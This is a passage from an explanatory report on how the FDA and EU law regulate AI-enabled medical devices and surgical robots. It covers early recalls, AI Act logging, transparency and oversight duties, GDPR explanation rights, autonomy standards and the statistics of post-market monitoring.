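According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also weighing whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. This trade-off is easier to defend for software that drafts X-ray reports, which a radiologist can correct, than for surgical devices, where monitoring would consist partly of recording irreversible injuries.

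Mondaq's account of a "break from the past" concludes that such an approach would almost certainly require changes to the law. In the meantime, the FDA expects to keep applying its current risk-based approach, and its head of digital health has described formal guidance as the goal, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Recalls soon after authorisation

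*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were recalled a total of 182 times, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors and for functions that failed or were slow. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many of the recalled devices had reached the market without clinical validation, which the 510(k) route often does not require.

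The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. About 94% of the devices had no recall, and those that did averaged three each, so a few products with many recalls may have a large influence on the figure. Limited evidence probably does let some faults through, which patients' doctors then find, but the 43% does not establish this.

The age of the devices matters too. Suppose a regulator authorises devices at a steady pace for four years, and every device has the same small chance of a recall in any month. Newer devices have not yet had time for a late recall, so the first year of each device's life makes up a large part of all the time on the market. With *T* years of authorisations, its share is

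(*T* − 0.5) / (*T*²/2)

which for *T* = 4 is 3.5/8, or 44%. A population of young devices would therefore produce a figure like the one in the study even if devices were no more likely to fail early than late. Most AI devices are fairly recent. A comparison with other devices of the same age would show whether the early recalls are unusual.

A recall also does not necessarily mean that anyone was hurt. Some recalls require only a software correction, and a manufacturer that monitors its product carefully may issue more recalls. The study is better evidence that faults are still found after authorisation than that AI devices are especially dangerous. Correcting a fault within a year may be tolerable for diagnostic software, but a surgical robot would need stronger evidence before its first sale, because a recall cannot help patients the robot has already injured.

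### The EU's device and AI rules

In the EU, a surgical robot has to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, which applies to all medical devices and does not mention AI. If a device is above the lowest risk class, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) checks that it meets the rules. Software must perform repeatably, reliably and as intended. The manufacturer must evaluate clinical evidence before the sale and keep collecting it afterwards, but none of these rules requires an explanation of the model.

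Rule 22 of the regulation puts treatment devices, such as closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators, in the highest class if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. A robot that identifies the duct and then cuts it arguably fits, although a manufacturer might answer that recognising anatomy is not diagnosis. Manufacturers of devices in the highest class generally have to carry out clinical investigations.

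The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. A medical device with AI counts as high-risk if a notified body must assess it, as is the case for a surgical robot. The Act's checks are part of the existing device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a second certificate. Four of the Act's articles deal most directly with opacity.

| Article | Main requirement | Limit for a surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
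| 12, logging | The system automatically records events throughout its life | No list of what a medical device must record |
| 13, transparency | Users can interpret the output and use it properly; instructions cover accuracy, known risks and oversight | Information that helps explain an output is due only "where applicable" |
| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely | No minimum warning time |
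| 86, explanation | People can ask how AI contributed to certain decisions about them | Does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is in a medical device |

Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and support monitoring after the sale. A robot that recorded only its start, stop and fault codes might satisfy this requirement, but investigators would also need the images and the model version to reconstruct a wrong cut. Manufacturers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Many delayed injuries come to light within that time, but some patients take longer to sue.

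Article 13 comes closer to requiring explanations, but its purpose is to ensure that the robot is used properly. A hospital needs to know how accurate the robot is, for which patients it works less well and what its warnings mean. If the robot has a function that explains its outputs, the instructions must describe it, but the article does not clearly oblige the manufacturer to build one. A surgeon can see that a blade is heading for the wrong tube without knowing why, although some lawyers might argue that surgeons cannot interpret a movement without knowing the reason for it.

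Article 14 could be the most demanding. It requires "effective" oversight, in proportion to the risk and the device's autonomy, and overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias. A stop button might not be enough for a robot that gives 1.2 seconds' warning of a wrong cut. The manufacturer would have good reason to slow the robot near vessels, show its path earlier or ask for approval before each cut, all of which are possible with a black-box policy.

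The Act's provisions on retraining resemble the American change control plans. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification. Other significant changes may require a new assessment.

Manufacturers do not have to meet these duties yet. The duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards manufacturers would use to show compliance were late. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. That proposal does not seem to have become law. If it became law, patients would lose the protections in Articles 12 to 14 unless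 the device rules included them.

### Rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only for decisions based on the high-risk uses in a separate list in the Act. The list includes deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and sorting emergency patients by urgency, but not surgery. Article 86 would therefore let patients ask what part an AI system played in a hospital's decision to send them to the back of an emergency queue, but it would not give that right to a patient whose duct a robot had cut.

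The gap is less serious than it looks, because the injured patient would learn little from exercising the right. It covers an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The hospital could truthfully answer that the robot's model had selected the movement from camera images while a surgeon watched. The patient would learn more from the log and a replay.

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, may add further requirements. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it applies, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Health data have extra protection, so an automated decision that uses them normally needs the patient's explicit consent or a basis in law.

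It is doubtful whether a robot's cut is a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. A hospital would say it is not, because the surgeon chose to use the robot and was able to stop it. The patient could reply that European data protection authorities have said a person's involvement must be real, not token, and that the surgeon had no influence over the cut if nobody could have stopped it. A court might still hold that Article 22 concerns decisions about people, such as refusing credit, rather than each movement of a machine. No ruling seems to have applied it to a surgical device. Blackman and Veerapen relied partly on European fundamental rights when they ruled out autonomous black-box models, but it is uncertain whether these provisions support a ban.

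If the right did apply, it would not require anyone to interpret the network's weights. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that supplying a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Investigators could produce this kind of counterfactual explanation for a surgical robot by running altered images through the archived model.

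Another GDPR right, which lets patients ask for a copy of their personal data, could be more useful in practice. In *FT v DW* (2023), the same court held that patients are entitled to a free first copy of their medical records, even if they want it for a lawsuit. A robot's recording of an identified patient's operation is probably personal data too, but the patient can't get a copy if the hospital has already deleted it.

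### Standards for degrees of autonomy

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has moved partway toward the universal autonomy standards that Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch want. Its technical report on medical equipment with a degree of autonomy, IEC TR 60601-4-1, gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment, IEC 80601-2-77, sets requirements for basic safety and essential performance. A certifier cannot use either document to determine how often a learned policy will choose the wrong tube.

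One objection to a standard scale is that it assigns levels to functions, while manufacturers sell whole robots. The same robot may follow the surgeon's hands for an hour and then sew by itself for five minutes. Levels also don't measure how much harm an error could cause, as the camera holder shows. And if a higher level meant a more expensive review, manufacturers would have a reason to understate their robots' autonomy. *The robotic PIANO* avoids the first problem by using a separate declaration for each automated function. The declaration would be more useful if it had to include measurable quantities, such as the shortest warning before an irreversible action.

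Another proposal is to certify robots in stages, much as hospitals let trainee surgeons do more as they improve. A robot might start by holding the camera, then hold tissue, and only later clip and cut. This would limit the harm from early faults, but good performance at one stage may be weak evidence of good performance at the next. A trainee who holds tissue well has also watched hundreds of cuts, whereas a policy for holding tissue may share no training data with a policy for cutting. Each stage would therefore need its own evidence, which would lengthen development and favour large manufacturers. These drawbacks are easier to justify for irreversible actions than for camera movements.

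### Monitoring after the sale

Continued monitoring is the most widely supported recommendation, but one hospital seldom has enough cases to do it alone. Suppose serious injuries normally occur in 3 of every 1,000 operations, and a faulty update doubles the rate. In 3,000 operations, the expected number of injuries would be 9 without the fault and 18 with it. An alarm set at 15 injuries would sound falsely about 4% of the time and detect the fault about 79% of the time. A hospital that performs 300 such operations a year would need ten years to collect these data, while a hundred such hospitals pooling their results would need about five weeks.

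Takeovers could give an earlier warning. If surgeons normally take over in 2 of every 100 operations and the fault raises this to 4, it takes 450 operations to reach the same expected counts of 9 and 18. The takeover rate can mislead, because surgeons also take over less often when they have grown too trusting, so a manufacturer would have to check the logs for errors that nobody interrupted.

Faults in a widely used device can be detected faster, but they also reach more patients quickly. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* (2026), an unofficial guide for manufacturers, surgeons performed more than 3.1 million procedures with da Vinci robots in 2025, or about 8,500 a day. If an update reached a fleet of that size at once and added 3 injuries per 1,000 operations, it would injure about 25 more patients every day. The manufacturer could release the update to a few hospitals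 first and continue only if their results were acceptable. Patients in those hospitals would bear more of the risk, so they should know that they are among the first to be treated with the updated device.

Regulators have not settled how manufacturers should monitor AI devices after approval. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* (Yoo and Bailey, 2025) describes the agency's request for practical ways to assess these devices in real use. Monitoring costs money and can reveal problems, so a manufacturer that does it voluntarily may look worse than a competitor that does not. Making it a condition of approval for every manufacturer of surgical robots would remove that disadvantage and give surgeons the patient figures they lack when they ask for consent.
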